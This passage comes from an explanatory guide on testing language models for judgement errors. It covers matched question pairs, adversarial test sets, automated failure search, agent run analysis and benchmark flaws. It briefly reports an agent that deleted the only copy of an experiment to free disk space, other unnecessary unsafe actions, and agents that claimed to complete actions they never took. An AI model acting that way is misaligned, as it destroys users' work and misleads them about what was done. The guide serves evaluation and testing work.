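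Li and colleagues support their claim that the curves have similar shapes by showing that they correlate at 0.80 or higher in all seven models, both for the car wash and for similar questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop. Any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that the shift is constant. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, the gap was 13.9 at 10 metres but 10.1 on average. The stronger evidence is that none of the car-wash curves was flat. The method made the models answer immediately, so the result may not hold for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

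### How the pairs in CORE-100 came about

The 142 everyday questions described earlier come from HOB, a set of 500 prompts by Li and colleagues. HOB also includes 141 questions rewritten so that the constraint no longer applies. The average score fell from 84.2% on the original questions to 73.9% on the rewritten ones, which suggests that some right answers to the originals came from a fixed tendency to choose the cautious option.

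HOB can't establish this, because its rewrites change too much. In one, a car wash before a road trip becomes a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions in a pair differ in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met the standard they later set for a close match.

They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with four versions each:

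- In the Active version, the hidden constraint applies.
- The Removed version changes one fact so that it doesn't. One scenario replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry.
- The Explicit version adds a clause that states the constraint, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry.
- The SalienceControl version adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and form, such as the one about the couch's cover.

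The Active and Removed versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, and never by more than two words. Claude drafted the texts, and five human raters judged every version of each of 141 candidate scenarios. Nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario passed only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the right action for each version and were reasonably confident. Two other people also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

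Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch of questions before giving it to any model, so it is possible to check that they didn't change the questions afterwards. Ten models then answered each prompt seven times by choosing between two labelled options, so a simple program could read the answers.

### Calculating selectivity

The score uses two proportions. The first, *p*_A, is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies. The second, *p*_R, is how often it chooses the same action after the constraint has gone. Selectivity is the difference between them:

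*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A perfect model has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 0, so *S* = 1. A model that always says "drive" has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 1, so *S* = 0. Selective balanced accuracy (SBA) converts this into an ordinary accuracy score, the average for the two versions:

SBA = (1 + *S*) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action every time the constraint applied, and 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity (*S*) is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its SBA is (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. GPT-5.4 chose the action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% when it didn't, so its *S* is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its SBA is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805. A tester who looked only at *p*_A would have scored these models at 100% and 92%.

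The table gives the results for all ten models. Li and colleagues calculated *S* before rounding, so it can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns.

| Model | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* | Rank by *p*_A | Rank by *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
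| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth. The exact order is uncertain because the error margins of the top five models overlap, as do those of the models ranked seventh to ninth. It is much clearer that *p*_A alone overstates every model's performance. SBA was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than *p*_A for all ten models, and every gap was statistically significant.

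### Two opposite errors

The gaps arise because the models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. When nothing required the cautious action, the raters chose it in about 10% of cases and the models in 12% to 39%. A garage's assistant with this fault could correctly tell customers to bring the car for a tyre change, but also tell them to bring it when they only want to pay a bill.

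The car-wash error also persists. In the 16 scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, the models chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for each of the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on these 16 scenarios, although exposure to the viral question may have helped them.

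Stating the constraint outright helped the models that had been missing it. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause, it raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and by less than 7 points for the others.

Prompts that told the model how to approach the question helped much less. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four models. One asked for step-by-step thinking, another for a list of the conditions the goal depends on, and the third for the steps or resources the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations, DeepSeek R1 with the third prompt, gave a statistically significant gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it raised *p*_R by 0.05 and hardly changed *p*_A.

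On HOB, the same list of conditions had seemed to help. It raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it did better on the rewritten questions. On the questions with an active constraint, its share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often when no constraint applied, while its *p*_A barely changed. A test with only car-wash questions would not have revealed this increase.

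### When the grader makes the error

Testers often have a second language model grade free-form answers against a rubric, a short description of what a good answer contains. For a matched pair, they may use one rubric for both versions. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 as the grader, on 480 answers that their program had already read correctly.

When the rubric described the original constraint, the grader marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. For example, if the rubric said that a drive-through requires a vehicle, the grader might reject a sensible answer to a question in which nobody was using the drive-through. The grader was right in all 480 cases when the rubric contained only the question, its correct answer and the model's response. A tester using the shared rubric would have concluded that the models over-applied constraints almost every time,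 when most of those errors were the grader's.

### Limits of the CORE-100 results

A customer asking for advice doesn't offer two labelled options. A model that has to pick A or B can't ask the customer a question, or recommend walking but add that the car needs to be there too. CORE-100 is also entirely in English, so it can't show how selective a model is in other languages.

The human score of 0.87 is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to drop scenarios that confused the raters, leaving those they had mostly agreed on. Li and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would need new raters. So the claim that nine of the ten models are less selective than people needs checking, especially for the four models that scored above the raters or within 0.06 of them.

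The collection dates from July 2026 and leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Fixed leanings inflate scores on unpaired questions regardless of which models are current, but the size of the inflation depends on the models.

### Writing a pair

The garage from the previous section can use the same method on a smaller scale.

1. Take one suspected error from the list, and write down the tempting cue and the fact that should overrule it. Here the cue is that the branch is close, and the fact is that the car has to be there.
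2. Write the question as a customer would, without stating that fact: "I need a new windscreen. Your branch is 200 metres away. Should I walk or drive?"
3. Change as few words as possible so that the fact no longer applies. If "windscreen" becomes "air freshener", the right answer changes to walking.
4. Write another version of the first question with an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the car. The right answer should still be to drive.
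5. Show each version to at least five people who haven't seen the others. Drop or rewrite the pair unless at least four of them choose the expected answer each time.
6. Put each version to the system several times in separate conversations, and swap the order of any labelled options. Grade each version against its own correct answer, then calculate *S* across many pairs.

The candidates that Li and colleagues rejected show what can go wrong in the first three steps. Some constraints did not hold reliably. For example, many jewellers replace watch batteries, and household bleach can chlorinate a pool. Another constraint depended on post-office rules for passport appointments, which the raters didn't know. One software scenario included the option of releasing code without testing it, and no small edit could make that the better choice.

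An edit can also change more than the tester intended, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic did. A detail meant to be irrelevant may matter. If the customer with the broken windscreen adds that the car has a flat battery, driving is no longer possible. A hint should not change the question either. HOB's most explicit version of the car-wash question asked how to get the car to the car wash, which reveals that the car has to be there.

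## Building adversarial test sets with people and with automated search

A list of suspected errors contains only the errors its writers thought of. For example, a customer whose car has just been serviced might ask the garage's assistant whether to walk or drive over to collect it. The customer can't drive the car there because it is already at the garage, but an assistant whose developers have corrected it for the car-wash question might well answer "drive". A tester who had written fifty pairs about bringing the car could easily miss this case.

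Testers build adversarial test sets to find errors that nobody has listed. They either ask people to make the system fail or have a program search for failures.

### People writing against a live model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had online workers write test items while a model answered them live. The task was inference, as in HANS, but with a passage of several sentences and three possible labels for a statement about it: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Each round had four steps:

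1. A worker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a statement that deserves that label but might mislead the model. The worker immediately sees the probability that the model gives each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
2. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard statements on which the writer and the checkers still disagree.
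3. The researchers train a stronger model on the new items together with older data. They keep some of the verified failures for a test set, including items by workers whose writing never appears in the training data.
4. The next round starts against the stronger model.

One passage explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The statement is false, but the model labelled it correct. Even here, one of the three people who checked the label chose "neither".

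The results for each round are below. RoBERTa is a stronger model of the same type as BERT. Guessing would score about 33% on each test set.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that workers tried to mislead | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several stronger RoBERTa models |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
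| Average time per verified error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |
| That model's score on the round's test set | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Misleading the model became harder after the first round. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because the researchers added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles, but it fell to 6.9% on passages from Wikipedia, the source for the earlier rounds. People with no training in linguistics could still mislead the strongest models of the time on about one item in twelve.

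In rounds 2 and 3, about half of the apparent errors turned out not to be real errors when checked, which matters for anyone copying this method. This happens because searching for disagreement between the model and the expected answer also finds questions whose expected answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong expected answer. A model that answers those 20 correctly and makes 20 real mistakes elsewhere will appear to fail 40 times, so the 2% of expected answers that are wrong account for half of the apparent failures.

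*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the loop into a public website with four tasks: inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Verified errors made up 33% to 44% of the items, depending on the task. The inference figure, 33.2%, is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues report for their three rounds, which supply nearly all of the same items. The two papers probably use different counting methods, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how often people can mislead a model. The models are also too old for the rates to apply to current systems.

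The website's more useful lessons are about getting people to write varied questions. For the positive-or-negative task, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were more diverse. A garage can likewise give its staff real customer messages to edit, with personal details removed. For hate speech, trained analysts took about half of the items in the later rounds and made a small change to each that reversed the right label, so that a failure became half of a matched pair.

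As simple attempts to fool a strong model stop working, writers turn to subtler ones, and the resulting questions can be too hard for most people even when their labels are correct. A model that fails such a question hasn't necessarily made a basic judgement error. Kiela and colleagues describe an earlier reading comprehension project in which people scored lower on the questions written against stronger models. They also predict that expert linguists will become essential for finding failures. The garage should therefore show the failures it finds, like its matched pairs, to people with no special knowledge of cars, and remove any that they also get wrong from the list of basic errors.

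Having people write test items is also slow and expensive. An item in Adversarial NLI cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with about 50 cents in an ordinary inference dataset, because many attempts fail to mislead the model. The cost rises as the model improves and more attempts fail.

### Adversarial filtering

A cheaper approach, called adversarial filtering, is to generate far more items than the test needs and keep the difficult ones. Zellers and colleagues used it to build *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a description of a scene from a video and picks what happens next. One ending is real, and a program generates the others.

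Programs that write endings leave traces of style, such as a preference for certain words or sentences of an unusual length, so a model could find the real ending without understanding the scene. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained a filter made of four small models that looked only at style. Together, the models used the lengths of the sentences, how predictable the wording was, which words the ending contained and the pattern of its most common words. Whenever the filter could easily tell a false ending from the real one, the researchers replaced the false ending with another candidate, then retrained the filter. The filter's accuracy fell from 60% to close to chance.

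The filter could remove only the cues that its four models could detect. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a research survey, SWAG misled most models when it came out but was "solved" soon after BERT appeared. BERT was much stronger than any model in the filter.

*HellaSwag* (2019), the successor to *SWAG*, tests common sense about physical situations. It used the strongest models then available to write and filter endings. The items were hard for those models, even after training on items of the same kind. But a stronger filter only delays the point at which newer models find the test easy. *HellaSwag* therefore recommends tests that change along with the models.

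For the garage, filtering could mean generating several thousand customer questions from templates, giving them to the assistant and keeping those it gets wrong. This needs expected answers that a program can check, and people still have to verify the failures. It also can't find errors that the templates don't cover. If no template mentions a car that is already at the garage, filtering ten times as many questions won't reveal mistakes about that situation.

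### Automated search with ProbeLLM

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using each result to help choose the next question. The program starts with questions from an existing test, and a language model (GPT-5.2 in the main experiments) writes new questions from the old ones. The questions form a tree, and each point in it stores one question, its correct answer, the tested model's answer and whether that answer was wrong. Similar searches also work on systems that don't use language, as in the attack on Go programs described in the section on repair.

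ProbeLLM extends the tree in two ways. In broad search, it groups the existing questions by similarity, picks a typical one from each group and has a new question written on a different topic. This might turn a question about the garage's opening hours into one about towing. In local search, it changes details of one question, such as the people or objects in it, to see whether the model fails similar questions too. This might replace a tyre change with a new windscreen.

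Because each question costs money, the program has to decide which branch of the tree to extend. For a branch *v*, let *N*(*v*) be the number of questions it has generated there so far and *E*(*v*) the number that the model got wrong. The estimated failure rate of the branch is

*p*(*v*) = *E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*)

If the program always chose the branch with the highest failure rate, it could spend its whole budget on the first weakness it found. It therefore adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited:

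score(*v*) = *p*(*v*) + β √(log *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

Here *u* is the point from which the branch grows, *N*(*u*) is the number of questions generated below *u*, and β sets the size of the bonus. If a count is zero, the formulas use 1 instead. The bonus shrinks each time the program visits the branch and grows slowly while the program visits other branches.

This example of one selection step uses invented numbers. The program has generated 20 questions for the garage's assistant and is choosing between two branches, with β set to 1.

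| Branch | Questions | Wrong answers | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the car for a repair | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | √(log 20 / 16) = 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Collecting the car afterwards | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | √(log 20 / 4) = 0.87 | 1.12 |

The program chooses the collection branch, although its failure rate is half that of the repair branch, because four questions are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If the assistant answers the next two collection questions correctly, that branch's score falls to 0.88 while the repair branch's rises to 0.94, so the program switches back. With β set to 0.5, it would have stayed with the repair branch from the start (0.72 against 0.68).

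The program follows the chosen branch, applying the same rule at each fork, until it reaches a question that can have another added below it. It then writes a new question, puts it to the model and updates the counts back up to the root. The failure rate of a branch therefore covers every question that grew from it.

The language model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to construct questions and establish their answers. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's reply with the established answer. These checks make a bad question less likely to count as a failure by the tested model, and Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the grading. However, the method only covers questions with definite answers. Code can check a sum and a search can check an opening time, but neither helps much in deciding whether a customer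 needs to bring the car, so the garage would still need people to supply or check the answers to questions like that.

### From single failures to failure modes

A search can return hundreds of wrong answers, which a tester then has to sort. ProbeLLM has a language model describe what went wrong in each case, then groups the failures using both the question and this description. It leaves out failures that resemble no others. Grouping by topic alone would put every tyre question together, even if the assistant got some wrong through bad arithmetic and others by failing to account for the car.

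To describe a group, it gives a language model a few typical failures and a few from the edge of the group. It pairs each edge case with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These successes keep the description from becoming too broad. Suppose the garage's assistant wrongly recommends walking to a nearby branch for new tyres, a windscreen and a wheel alignment. "Recommends walking to nearby branches when the car is needed" would fit all three. But if the assistant is right when the customer writes "I need to bring my car in for new tyres", a better description is that it makes the mistake when the customer doesn't mention bringing the car, which the tester can use to decide what to vary next.

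Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on new questions. A program generated these from five existing tests, favouring questions that models were likely to get wrong. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, and between 35% and 75% of those based on HellaSwag items. Because the questions were new and selected for difficulty, the second range does not measure error rates on HellaSwag itself.

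The researchers compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Questions answered wrongly, across the five tests | Failures that fitted no group |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 38–67% | 60.9% |
| PAIR | 35–46% | 77.2% |
| ProbeLLM | 71–90% | 37.0% |

The comparison with PAIR is not quite fair, because its designers built it to make models break their safety rules, not to find wrong answers. A high error rate alone also doesn't show that a program has found many different weaknesses, since it could reach 90% by testing the same one repeatedly.

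The number of groups is better evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the failures from the existing tests formed 4 groups and those from ProbeLLM formed 19, although each set contained about 240 grouped failures. For DeepSeek V3.2, the number rose from 4 to 10. The search therefore found more kinds of failure, at least as the grouping program defines them. It cost less than ten cents per question on average.

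Many of the failures ProbeLLM found are not basic judgement errors, because few people could answer the questions either. One dense cluster concerned nuclear dynamics, and as models improved, some of their remaining failures shifted to specialities such as hyperfine splitting, a detail of atomic physics. Automated search concentrates on whatever topics the model fails at, so a tester who wants basic errors has to restrict the questions to everyday matters and have ordinary people check the results. Nobody seems to have published a version of ProbeLLM with that restriction.

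### Finding the first mistake in a long run

An assistant that books appointments might look up a different customer with the same surname, then find a free slot, make the booking and send a confirmation without another error. To learn from the failure, a tester has to find the step where it began, which may be long before the final result.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using runs by AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. They collected 1,851 runs of computer work in a text terminal, 565 of software repair and 102 of biological data analysis. These add up to 2,518, but the paper's introduction gives 2,620. The paper is still a draft, with placeholders for some results.

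Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from any path that could still solve the task. The two people agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

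After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that difference may come from hard tasks, on which agents make more mistakes throughout. Testers cannot rely on reading the end of a run, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs.

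A successful result can also hide serious errors. In one run that counted as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task, and a simple keyword search missed 77% of them.

Reading runs of up to 200 steps is slow, so testers would like to have a language model do it. The researchers asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best models identified the exact step in 26.8% of software repair runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% of terminal runs (GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% on the biology runs, but those averaged only ten steps, and just 38 of them had failed. The models often came close. In software repair, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7%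 of the time. A model's answer could therefore help a person decide where to start reading.

Deciding whether a run failed at all was easier, but the models made opposite errors. In software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of the failures. A tester who relied on either model alone would get a badly distorted set of failures.

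Even human readers can't always identify a single first mistake. In about 43% of failed runs, the problem built up over several weak decisions, with no clear turning point. Rahman and colleagues exclude these runs from their analysis of first mistakes, so the 69.5% figure covers only runs that went wrong at an identifiable step.

### Testing an explanation with new tasks

If a language model often picks the wrong step as the cause of an agent's failure, its explanation of that failure needs to be tested. ProbeAgent, a later system by some of the ProbeLLM researchers, does this by checking whether the agent makes the same mistake on new tasks.

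*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests an agent in three stages. First, the program builds a task in a working software environment, runs the agent and has a language model explain any failure by identifying the wrong or missing action, the circumstances that triggered it and a possible correction. Second, it builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the setting, and runs the same agent on them to see whether the error recurs. Third, it groups similar failures and describes them, using nearby failures of other kinds to keep each description specific.

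Suppose the garage's assistant tells a customer that it has moved an appointment, but never sends the change to the booking system. One explanation is that it stops after planning an action. Sibling tasks could ask it to cancel a tow truck or order a part. If it again announces the action without carrying it out, that supports the explanation. If it does both correctly, the cause might be specific to moving appointments.

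Building such tasks is error-prone. Before using a task, ProbeAgent checks that a known solution passes and that doing nothing fails. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, this check rejected 349 candidates, and a review of the instructions and scoring rejected another 638. The most common fault was that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. A tester who checked only that the known solution passed would have accepted many of these tasks.

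The system ran on 22 combinations of a model and a harness, and collected 1,244 failures with explanations. Its descriptions separate errors that a label such as "incomplete" would combine. For example, some agents planned a necessary step but never took it, while others kept researching until the run ended and never created the file they had to deliver.

The sibling tests are the most informative part. The program proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 of them within its budget. An error counted as recurring agent behaviour if it appeared in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

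| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings were available | 25 |

Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the standard, and 48 had no support at all. Some of those 48 may still be correct, because an error that appears in 30% of siblings would be absent from a set of three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). But these results are a good reason not to start repairing an agent based on one convincing explanation.

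The number of failure modes also needs some caution, because the 1,244 failures fell into 565 groups, or about two per group, and many of the groups are too small to show a recurring pattern. Only 27 groups included failures from more than one combination of model and harness. In a small check, two people judged 30 failures and accepted the assigned description 90% of the time. This supports the accuracy of the descriptions, but doesn't show that each one names a common error. Huang and colleagues point out that their failure counts aren't a fair comparison of agents, because each search adapted to the agent it was testing.

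### The selection objection

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to using adversarial sets to measure ability, mainly because the score depends on how the researchers chose the items. They note that anyone could build an unreasonable test for any imperfect model by collecting its errors.

Adversarial NLI shows how large this effect can be. BERT scored 0% on the first round's test set because the researchers had built it entirely from BERT's failures. The same model scored 91.3% on SNLI, an ordinary inference test. Neither figure measures how often BERT would fail for real users. Readers are unlikely to mistake the 0% for an estimate of that rate, but they could more easily make this mistake with a 60% error rate on a generated test set.

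Bowman and Dahl also worry that such a set favours models that are "different without being better". Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, with no overlap. If a tester builds a set from the first model's failures, that model scores 0% and the other scores 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000. The set also leaves out everything the first model could already do. If the garage's assistant always handles towing correctly, its adversarial set will contain no towing questions, so testing on that set won't detect an update that breaks this ability.

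Failures vary in how specific they are to one model. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data as BERT, correctly answered 47.6% of the items BERT had failed, so almost half of that test set reflected BERT's particular weaknesses more than the difficulty of inference. BERT was not used to select the items in the later two rounds, but without training on any of the rounds it scored only about 29% on each of these two, which is below chance. After training on all three rounds, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored within five points of one another on the last two. Those errors were evidently common to the models of the time, although these three had similar designs.

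Using several models in the loop makes the test set less dependent on any one of them. Kiela and colleagues recommend this, but concede that the items may still not suit future models. Another option is to select items without using models, as Gardner and colleagues deliberately did for their contrast sets.

A tester may, however, want to discover errors rather than measure ability. One verified failure proves that the error exists, however the tester found it. Kiela and colleagues similarly argue that the worst case matters more than the average when a system does critical work. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If the assistant gives dangerous advice about brakes in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 500 conversations has about a 95% chance of containing no examples. A person who deliberately tries to get such advice may succeed in an afternoon.

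This reply justifies using adversarial tests to discover failures, but it doesn't justify using their scores to compare models or predict performance. With enough attempts, people can probably find a failure in any system, so finding one doesn't settle whether the garage should release its assistant. That depends on how much harm the error would do and how often customers would run into it, and estimating how often requires a separate sample.

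For a fairer adversarial comparison, Bowman and Dahl suggest measuring how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. The garage could give the same staff an hour with each of two assistants, in random order, and count the verified failures. This avoids favouring the model that wasn't used to choose the questions. The result would still depend on who was searching, and a search that finds nothing may just have been too short.

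The different kinds of set therefore support different conclusions:

| Set | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people wrote and others verified | The error exists, and a known amount of effort was enough to find it | How often customers will encounter it |
| Adversarially filtered items | A good score doesn't come from the cues that the filter removed | A fair comparison between the model used as a filter and other models |
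| Failures from automated search | A broad list of possible failure modes for people to check | Treating the failure rate of a branch as the rate in normal use |
| Sibling tasks | An agent repeats an error when the setting changes | What in its training caused the error |
| Random sample of real requests | How often the more common errors occur | The absence of rare errors |

It makes sense for the garage to keep the failures found by people and automated search in one file and the random sample in another, so that nobody averages the two. For each failure, the tester should record the model, the harness and the number of attempts it took to find. Failures should stay in the file even after a new version passes them, because a later update can bring them back.

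## Checking that the error is real and estimating how often it occurs

The garage's tester now has a file of apparent failures. Some will turn out to be mistakes in the test, and others will be questions that people get wrong too. A real error may happen once in two conversations or once in two thousand, and the decision about release depends heavily on how often it happens.

### Faults in the test

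Careful test makers still publish faulty items. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, gives a model 500 real bugs from published software to fix and checks each repair automatically. OpenAI selected the 500 in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team re-examined any fault they reported.

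They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. For example, one check required a function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the checks covered things the task hadn't asked for, such as fixes for two extra bugs. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the test, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so they could account for much of the remaining 19.1%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page now labels the test "Flawed".

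Easier tests have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older tests to make what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

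They then counted how many errors remained for an average model:

| Test | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On more than half of the tests, faults in the test itself caused most of the apparent errors. But the Winograd questions are the closest to basic judgement, and nearly all the errors on those were real. In one question, somebody without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, which date from January 2025 or earlier, answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

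Cleaning also exposed errors that the noise had hidden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and then rounded up to 738 because the number of buses had to be whole. To find out whether this was a fluke, Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems. The model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

To save work, they gave every question to several models and inspected by hand only those that at least one model got wrong. This misses any question on which all the models agree with a wrong key. It is also lopsided, since it removes unfair failures but leaves undeserved passes. The tester can adapt the method as follows:

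1. Have two people answer the question without seeing the expected answer or the assistant's reply. If they disagree with each other or with the key, correct the question or drop it.
2. Look for missing facts and contradictions, such as a branch that the question describes as both open and closed.
3. Read the assistant's full reply, and check that the grader didn't reject a sensible answer for its wording or for omitting something the customer never asked about. A rubric shared between the two halves of a matched pair needs the same check.
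4. Repeat the question in new conversations, using the version of the assistant that customers will get.
5. Put a random sample of passes through the same steps.

Reading the responses that passed can reveal correct answers with bad reasoning. In Wunderlich's test for Opper, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. When he repeated the question ten times, the model gave the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk.

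### How people do on the same question

The 53 models in Wunderlich's test received only the car-wash question, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasons. After the single run, in which 11 were right, he asked each model ten more times, 530 calls in all:

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 33 |

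The five models that were always right were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. A single run would have misled a tester in both directions, since Sonar was right the first time but in 0 of 10 later runs, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time but right in 6 of 10. The article recommends supplying models with context as a remedy, and Opper sells software that does this, but the company also published the data from every run.

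The survey company Rapidata put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". This meets the definition of a basic judgement error because most people were right, although more than a quarter chose the wrong option. With so many people, random sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is how carefully they read the question. Rapidata reports that in another project it collected 15,000 answers from 5,103 people in about two minutes. It recommends getting at least five answers to each question and taking the majority.

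If the garage's five raters were no more attentive than these people, the car-wash question would often fail the screening described earlier, because the chance that at least four of the five would choose "drive" is only 56% (0.715⁵ + 5 × 0.715⁴ × 0.285). A tester should include simple control questions to identify people who aren't reading. Giving some people the matched version, in which walking is right, would also show whether they tend to choose "drive" whatever the question says.

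GPT-5's seven right answers out of ten and the 71.5% of people who answered correctly measure different things, so they are not enough to support Wunderlich's comment that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question on different runs. Each person presumably answered once, so 71.5% could mean that about seven in ten people would always get it right and the rest would always get it wrong.

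### Where is the car?

Some of the people who chose "walk" may have assumed the car was already at the car wash, since the question doesn't say where it is. In that case, walking is right. A listener might even favour that reading, because someone whose dirty car was outside the house would hardly need to ask.

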